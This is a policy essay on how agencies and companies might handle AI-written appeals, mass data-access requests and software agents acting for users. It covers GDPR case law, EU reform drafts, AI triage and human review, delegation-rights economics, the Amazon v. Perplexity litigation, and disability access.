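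Etherington, a lawyer at a firm that works in this field, thinks regulators already have most of the powers they need. A regulator can ask what an unclear complaint means, narrow its scope, provide a template or set a reasonable page limit. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* gives similar advice to schools, hospitals and other organizations. It adds that forceful AI-written letters can lead to a legal confrontation over a problem that a conversation might have solved.

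A page limit could save a lot of time. If 1,500 appeals average 80 pages and staff spend two minutes on each page, reading them takes 4,000 hours. Reading a two-page statement from each person takes 100 hours. Staff would also read the parts of the attached evidence that the statements cite, so the saving would be smaller but probably still large.

The limit should apply to argument, not evidence, because Ana may need to attach a full year of payslips to prove her income. Some people also find it harder to write two clear pages than ten confused ones. They could use a chatbot to shorten their letter, or the agency could take their statement by phone. A template with three questions would help too: which decision is wrong, what is wrong with it, and which document proves this?

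Etherington points out that good writing has also become weaker evidence of a good case. Caseworkers once had some reason to think that a clear, well-organized letter came from someone who understood the facts. They now need to rely more on documents from the time of the events and, where something is unclear, on talking to the person. This is fairer to people who write badly, although talking to someone takes longer than reading a letter.

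### When is a request excessive?

Under the GDPR, an organization may refuse a request for personal data, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Repetition can make a request excessive. The organization must prove that the exception applies.

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted this exception narrowly. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2025), a man had sent Austria's data protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The court held that the number alone did not make them excessive, and that the authority had to show an abusive intention. In an earlier case about medical records, the court ruled that people do not need to give a reason for requesting their data.

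In *Brillen Rottler*, decided on March 19, 2026, the EU Court of Justice ruled that even a person's first request for their data can be excessive if its only purpose is to obtain compensation for a breach. A man living in Austria had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data less than two weeks later. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* reports the company's argument that he did this systematically, waiting for companies to refuse so that he could demand compensation.

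The person's intention matters more than the number of requests, according to HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*. As evidence of intention, the organization can point to the time between the person providing their data and requesting access to it, and to the person's other conduct. Media reports or blog posts about a pattern of requests and damages claims can also serve as evidence, but the burden of proof is high, as Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* notes. Wrongly refusing a request can be costly, because the CJEU also held that violating the right of access can itself entitle someone to damages, according to eh.at's *Access, Abuse, Damages*.

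This rule protects organizations against people like the newsletter subscriber, but does little to help them handle large numbers of honest requests. If Ana lived in the EU and her operator sent the shop 600 identically worded requests in one day, each for a different customer, the shop would have to answer all of them, because each customer would have asked only once and might simply want her data. The GDPR does let the shop take up to two further months when requests are complex or numerous.

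### EU proposals to narrow the right of access

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a wider exception as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Arthur Cox's *GDPR and ePrivacy* explains that an organization could refuse an access request from someone who abused their GDPR rights for "purposes other than the protection of their data". The organization would have to prove the abuse only to a reasonable level. The Commission also wanted to treat overly broad requests as excessive.

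*The Ominous Omnibus* (2025), a Verfassungsblog essay by the researcher René Mahieu, argues that the wording is ambiguous and could cover either only abusive requests, which organizations may already refuse, or every request with a purpose other than data protection. Mahieu also thinks a purpose test would not work, because an organization cannot know why someone is asking, and people could claim to care about data protection. Software would strengthen this objection, since an operator could add that claim to every letter.

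People also use access requests for good purposes that have little to do with privacy. Six Uber drivers used them to learn how the company's software affected their work, and in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose some of the information. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a trade union institute's study that applied the proposed changes to this and three other cases. The study concluded that employers would have more grounds to resist requests, and that workers might need legal help just to get data about themselves.

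National governments have moved toward the court's approach. In a compromise draft dated May 27, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents them, based the exception on a demonstrated "abusive intention" instead of the person's purpose. Examples of abuse include sending excessive numbers of nearly identical requests solely to harm the organization, a deliberate intention to burden public authorities, and an intention to adversely affect a court case. Under the draft, repeated requests are not automatically excessive, though they may point to abuse.

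The last example could cause trouble for a worker who requests data to prepare a lawsuit, since her employer might say that she wants to affect the case. The draft also refers to the intention of the person whose data it is, so it does not clearly cover an operator who maliciously uses software to flood a company with requests on behalf of customers who honestly want their data.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expected to agree on its position in February, after which Parliament and the governments would negotiate with the Commission, reports Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until they finish, organizations must apply the existing exception as the court has interpreted it.

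### Should AI read the filings?

It seems natural for institutions to use software to read appeals if software can write an eighty-page one in a minute. Most of the AI tools that Schmitz and colleagues found in government do one step of the work. For example, British planning authorities use them to analyze public comments, and Brazil's benefits authority uses them to detect fake medical certificates. Using AI to summarize a letter is much less risky than using it to refuse an appeal.

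Suppose an agency receives 1,500 appeals, and 450 of them deserve to succeed. An AI tool sorts them into strong and weak and is right 90 percent of the time for both groups.

| | Tool says strong | Tool says weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should succeed | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Should fail | 105 | 945 | 1,050 |
| Total | 510 | 990 | 1,500 |

If the agency automatically refuses the 990 appeals in the weak group, 45 people lose money they are owed. Letting them ask for a human review helps only those who ask. If half of the 45 ask, and the reviewers correct every mistake, 22 or 23 people still lose the money.

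Automatic approval shifts the cost of errors onto the agency. If each appeal is about a single payment of $200, automatically approving all 510 appeals in the strong group would lead to $21,000 in wrong payments. If staff spent an hour reading each one, at $50 an hour, the review would cost $25,500, so automatic approval is slightly cheaper. But if each appeal is worth $4,800, as Ana's may be, the wrong payments would total $504,000, and staff should read them all. Access requests need even more caution, since a mistaken approval can send someone's file to a stranger.

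A safer use of AI is to prepare each case for a person to decide. The tool could summarize Ana's appeal, link every statement to the page it came from and list the documents that support it. The main danger is omission. If the summary leaves out a mention on page 63 that Ana now supports her mother, the caseworker may never learn that she qualifies for more. The agency could ask Ana to check the summary before anyone decides. It should also have staff read a random sample of cases in full to find out how often the summaries miss something important.

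A tool's mistakes can also be more uniform than those of staff. A tired caseworker may misread a few letters, but a model that misunderstands a certain kind of payslip may do so in every case, and people with the same employer would then all lose for the same reason. Senders can also put instructions to the tool inside a filing (prompt injection), so the agency should prevent those instructions from affecting how the tool ranks the filing.

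### What a human appeal requires

EU law already restricts automated refusals. The GDPR generally gives people the right not to face a fully automated decision with serious consequences. It makes exceptions for decisions needed for a contract, decisions based on the person's consent, and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The Council's May draft keeps these protections, but it would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

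Institutions need more than a person somewhere in the process. Turki describes a related Dutch case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard their side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

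The reviewer of Ana's appeal should therefore see her original letter as well as the tool's summary, and have the time and power to reverse the decision. The agency can check whether reviewers are really examining appeals by comparing their results with its random sample. In the example above, about 4.5 percent of the appeals in the weak group deserve to succeed. If reviewers looked at every appeal in that group and reversed the decision in only 0.5 percent of them, they would probably be approving the tool's work without examining it.

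### When both sides use software

AI could also make disputes longer. As Etherington observes, complainants can now produce several rounds of detailed arguments almost instantly, while a regulator must still consider each one. If the regulator also automates its replies, neither side has much reason to end the exchange.

Suppose each reply from the agency prompts another letter from the claimant with probability *q*. The average number of letters per case is then 1/(1 − *q*). If writing back takes an evening, *q* might be 0.3, which gives about 1.4 letters. If a software agent answers automatically, *q* might rise to 0.8, which gives five letters. An agency that halved the time it spent on each letter would still have more work than before.

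Automated replies may raise *q* further. CMS warns that an organization answering complaints with AI risks breaching confidentiality and introducing errors, and that an impersonal tone can create more conflict. If the reply misses the point of Ana's letter, she has good reason to write again.

Limiting the number of rounds addresses this more directly than faster software does. The agency could send Ana one decision with reasons and accept one response, restricted to new evidence or a specific error. If she still disagreed, she could speak to a person with the power to change the result, and she would keep her right to go to court. The agency would need to make an exception for important evidence that arrived late, because a claimant whose doctor takes two months to send a report is not abusing the process.

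## May an institution refuse to deal with software agents?

Suppose the benefits agency accepts Ana's identity, her right to appeal, and her software agent's authority to file the appeal for her, but rejects the filing because its online portal is for humans only. It insists that she fill in and submit the form herself.

A ban on software agents mainly affects software that logs in, completes forms and submits them. If Ana sends a letter herself, the agency usually cannot tell whether software drafted it. The ban is easiest to enforce against agents that identify themselves, so it gives operators a reason to hide them.

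### The case for a presumption of access

Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be free to use it through an authorized software agent. Their main reason is that delegation creates no new entitlement. Ana's software exercises her own right to appeal, so an agency that blocks the software blocks Ana. They compare the software to a surrogate who makes medical decisions with a patient's authority, and to a web browser, which a site should not choose for its visitors.

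One could reply that services often forbid people to lend their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend may get something he would otherwise have to pay for, while software gains nothing. That is less clearly true of the software's operator, which earns a fee and may want Ana's data.

A more serious difficulty is that people cannot delegate some rights. Ana may vote and take a driving test, but she cannot send someone else to do either. The argument therefore works only when the law's purpose is to get something done for Ana, no matter who does it. This is true of an opt-out but not of testimony. The medical comparison is also weaker for most people who use software agents, because they can act for themselves.

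Pattison and colleagues would let an institution depart from this presumption and restrict software agents to prevent a concrete harm, if the restriction helps, no milder measure would work, and its drawbacks do not outweigh its benefits. Acceptable reasons include fraud, server costs and other people's privacy. Protecting a company's competitive position is probably not acceptable, and neither is a purely speculative risk. Institutions would have to disclose what they block, and software agents would have to identify themselves and show that someone had authorized them.

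US law does not yet generally presume that institutions must deal with software agents. The power-of-attorney rules that penalize unreasonable refusals protect human and corporate representatives, not programs. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could already act against companies that secretly block software agents while advertising open access, but they acknowledge that the agency could not create a general right of access by rule.

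### Why an institution might insist on a person

Institutions watch for signs that a thief has taken over an account, such as a login from an unfamiliar computer or a form completed faster than anyone can type. Ana's software agent may produce both. If the agency stops treating these signs as suspicious, it will find it harder to notice her former partner using her password.

Software agents can also burden a website with traffic. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent handling a single request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user, though this is an informal estimate. Rate limits can address much of the problem without a ban.

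Another concern is other people's data. Ana's benefit file may include her new partner's income or her child's medical details. She may be entitled to read them, but her consent does not determine whether her operator may copy them to its servers.

Finally, an institution may want a person to take responsibility for a statement. When Ana writes that she lost her job in May, she can answer questions about it and risks a penalty if she is lying. If software wrote and sent the sentence without her reading it, there may have been no person who believed it when the agency received it. Better software could reduce the other problems, but even a perfectly written statement is not testimony unless Ana adopts it as her own.

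These reasons mostly support setting conditions on software rather than banning it completely. The agency could require a secure login and proof of the software's authority, limit which files it can open, and ask Ana to confirm the facts. A total ban would pass the test Pattison and colleagues propose only if these milder measures did not work.

### Three ways to allocate control

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to examine who should decide whether software may operate an account. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do, in her name, what she is already permitted to do herself. She can revoke the software's authority at any time. The right does not let software bypass security or copy a whole website.

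The model has three parties: a user, an operator and a platform (the company that runs the website or app). Each invests before they agree on how to share the gains. The user sets up instructions, the operator adapts its software to the platform, and the platform pays for security and infrastructure. Much of this investment is useless elsewhere, so a platform that can block the software afterwards can demand a larger share, a problem economists call hold-up.

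| Who has control? | Can the platform refuse the software? | Who invests too little? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Yes, for any reason | The user and the operator, because the platform may block them after they have paid |
| User | No, if she authorized it | The operator invests too little in safety, because others bear part of the harm |
| User, if the software is certified | Only if it fails or breaches the standard | Both problems shrink, but the cost of certification may keep some operators out |

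Zhang and Xu divide the gains using the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose, using invented figures, that the user, platform and operator together create $120 of value. The user and platform can create $60 without the operator, and the operator and platform can create $30 without the user. The user and operator can create nothing without the platform if it can ban the software, but they can create $30 if the user has a protected right.

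| | User's share | Operator's share | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | $40 | $25 | $55 |
| User control | $45 | $30 | $45 |

The user and operator each gain $5 because they have a better alternative when they bargain, even if they never have to work without the platform. A larger share gives them more reason to invest.

User control does not solve the safety problem. In the model, the operator receives only a third of the benefit from reducing risk. It therefore would not spend $40 on extra security work that prevents $90 of harm, because its share of the benefit is $30.

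Certified delegation is meant to solve both problems. The software must have the user's explicit, revocable authorization, use only the data it needs, respect rate limits and keep reliable logs. The operator must be able to handle security incidents such as prompt injection, and must accept responsibility if the software exceeds its scope. Certification for one task does not cover another, and riskier tasks face stricter standards. A platform may not refuse certified software merely because it is automated. It may suspend the software over a documented breach, but it must give reasons and allow the operator to appeal.

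In Zhang and Xu's main simulation, platform control loses 19.5 percent of the value that ideal investment would create, user control loses 17.5 percent and certified delegation loses 9.5 percent. The simulations are illustrative, and their inputs do not come from any real platform. The published numbers also do not follow from the published equations. For example, the formula for output gives about 16.8 in the ideal case, but Zhang and Xu report 12.39.

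The comparison also somewhat favors certification because the model treats an operator's work on safety and usefulness as a single investment, so a rule that requires more safety also makes the software more useful. In reality, an operator could spend money on better logs without improving the service. The model is better for explaining the incentives than for estimating the size of the gains.

### A benefits agency has no competitors

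The model covers commercial platforms, but hold-up could also affect public services. An operator has little reason to build software for one state's appeal form if the agency could ban it next month. The operator might instead offer a general tool that writes long letters, which the agency would find harder to process than completed forms.

Other parts of the model fit public bodies less well. A shop that blocks popular software may lose customers, which Zhang and Xu count among the costs of resisting. Pattison and colleagues similarly hope that people will leave services that openly block their software agents. Ana cannot move her appeal to a rival agency, so the threat of people leaving does not protect her.

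The model also assumes that the parties can bargain over the value of using an account. But if the agency owes Ana $200 a month, it may not keep part of the money in return for accepting her software. If a ban on the software leads her to give up, she loses money she is already legally owed.

A public agency usually has no competing assistant or advertising business to protect, so some of the motives that worry Zhang and Xu are less likely. But it may want fewer appeals, especially if its budget assumes that many people will not claim. These differences support a stronger presumption of access for public bodies than for shops, as long as the agency can set conditions that protect its files and the accuracy of its decisions.

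Who certifies the software also matters more when people use it to exercise legal rights than when they use it to shop. Zhang and Xu discuss certification by the platform, by government and by independent auditors under public oversight. Government certification may prevent a shop from excluding its rivals, but a benefits agency would have a conflict of interest if it certified the software that people use to appeal its decisions. An independent body would be a better choice.

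Certification, like a strict token requirement, could shut out Ana if she runs open-source software on her laptop, because there may be no company to pay for the tests. The agency could let uncertified software fill in the form but require Ana to log in and submit it herself.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most closely watched US dispute over such bans is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

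In its suit against Perplexity, Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its software agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case involving Facebook and Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, soon paused her order.

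The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on August 4. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical details that decided the case. Comet runs on the user's computer, which requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

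The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They limited their decision to access under the two hacking laws and to the facts before them. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization, or whether a developer could ever control its software closely enough to count as the one gaining access.

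Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court, alleging that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store. The August ruling concerned only a preliminary order, so new evidence about how Comet works could still change the result.

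### What the ruling means for legal rights

The ruling supports the view that a software agent is its user's instrument. If Ana's software runs on her laptop and opens the shop's privacy form, the shop would probably have trouble suing the developer under the hacking laws. The ruling helps much less if her operator logs in from its own servers, because the operator may then be the one gaining access.

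It may also move the risk to Ana. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A shop could therefore try to ban software agents in its terms and close Ana's account if she used one.

Terms that bar software agents should be harder to enforce when the agent is exercising a legal right than when it is shopping. California's privacy law lets consumers use authorized agents and voids contract terms that waive or limit the rights it gives them. A shop that closed Ana's account because her operator sent an opt-out would also risk breaking the law's ban on retaliation. But the law does not give her software a right to browse the shop's other pages.

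The Amazon case leaves open whether an institution must process a filing. A benefits agency could let Ana's software log in without committing to accept her appeal, and might still have to consider the same appeal if it refused the login and she mailed it instead. Any conditions the agency sets for electronic filing must comply with the statute that gives Ana her appeal and with the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

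### Acts that need the person

The law sometimes requires Ana's own knowledge, decision or presence. When it requires only the information on a form, banning software agents makes filing harder without giving the institution anything useful.

| Act | Does it need Ana? | What the institution can reasonably require |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an opt-out | No; a browser can already do it automatically | Enough detail to find the account or browser |
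| Filling in an appeal form and attaching payslips | No | A readable form and genuine documents |
| Declaring under penalty of perjury that a debt is not hers | Yes | Her own signature, after she has read the statement |
| Giving evidence at a hearing | Usually, if the facts are in dispute | Her own answers, with an interpreter or other help if needed |
| Withdrawing an appeal | Her decision, but not her typing | Confirmation by phone or through a secure login |

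Zhang and Xu would require extra confirmation for irreversible payments, changes to security settings, and "legally binding submissions". The last category is too broad for legal filings, because it covers routine opt-outs as well as acts such as withdrawing an appeal.

At a hearing, a judge can ask Ana why her payslips show different hours and follow up on her answer. If software answered for her, the judge would hear a plausible explanation instead of what she remembers. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeals court, played a video of an AI-generated man presenting his argument. The judges stopped it within moments because he had not told them the speaker was not real. The case against using an avatar was weaker than it would have been for a witness, because Dewald was making a legal argument, not testifying. He might have avoided the confrontation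 by telling the judges about the avatar in advance.

Many hearings are only about the law or about documents that both sides accept. The agency could decide such a case in writing if Ana agrees, and her software could then do most of the preparation.

### Disability and language

Pattison and colleagues point out that a ban on software agents fits poorly with the law's acceptance of screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a screen reader leaves the user to choose what to do. Voice-control software is closer to an agent, since it clicks and types on command. A software agent that fills in a form from one spoken instruction does more, but no obvious technical line separates it from voice-control software.

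Some people need an agent to fill in the form for them. A man with a brain injury may be able to explain over the phone why a decision is wrong but lose track of a six-page form. If he has to type it himself, he may be unable to complete the appeal. A human helper might be able to fill it in, but he may not have one, or may not want a relative to read his medical records.

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies to make reasonable changes to their rules for disabled people, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. Letting software complete a form seems unlikely to do that, but letting it testify at a hearing might, because hearings are held partly to get the person's own account. An agency might also meet its duty by having staff fill in the form over the phone. The law therefore gives a disabled person a good argument against an inflexible ban, but not necessarily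 a right to use a particular software agent.

If Ana's mother reads only Spanish, a software agent could also translate the refusal letter, ask her questions in Spanish and complete the English form. Without it, she might rely on a grandchild, who could misunderstand the letter or learn about debts she wanted to keep private. But a translation error could make her concede the appeal, for example if her statement that she received the money is translated as an admission that she was not entitled to it. The agency should keep her Spanish answers with the translation and use a qualified interpreter at any hearing.

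Enforcing a ban by looking for machine-written text would be especially unfair to people writing in a second language. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven AI detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 percent of a set of English essays by nonnative speakers. Newer detectors may do much better, but even an accurate one would flag people who used software to translate their own words.

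An agency could keep its ban on software agents and grant exceptions on request, but a person who cannot manage the appeal form may not manage the exception form either. She may also have to reveal a disability that is irrelevant to her appeal. It would be simpler to let everyone use software for the form and, when the facts are in dispute, have a caseworker call the person to hear her account.
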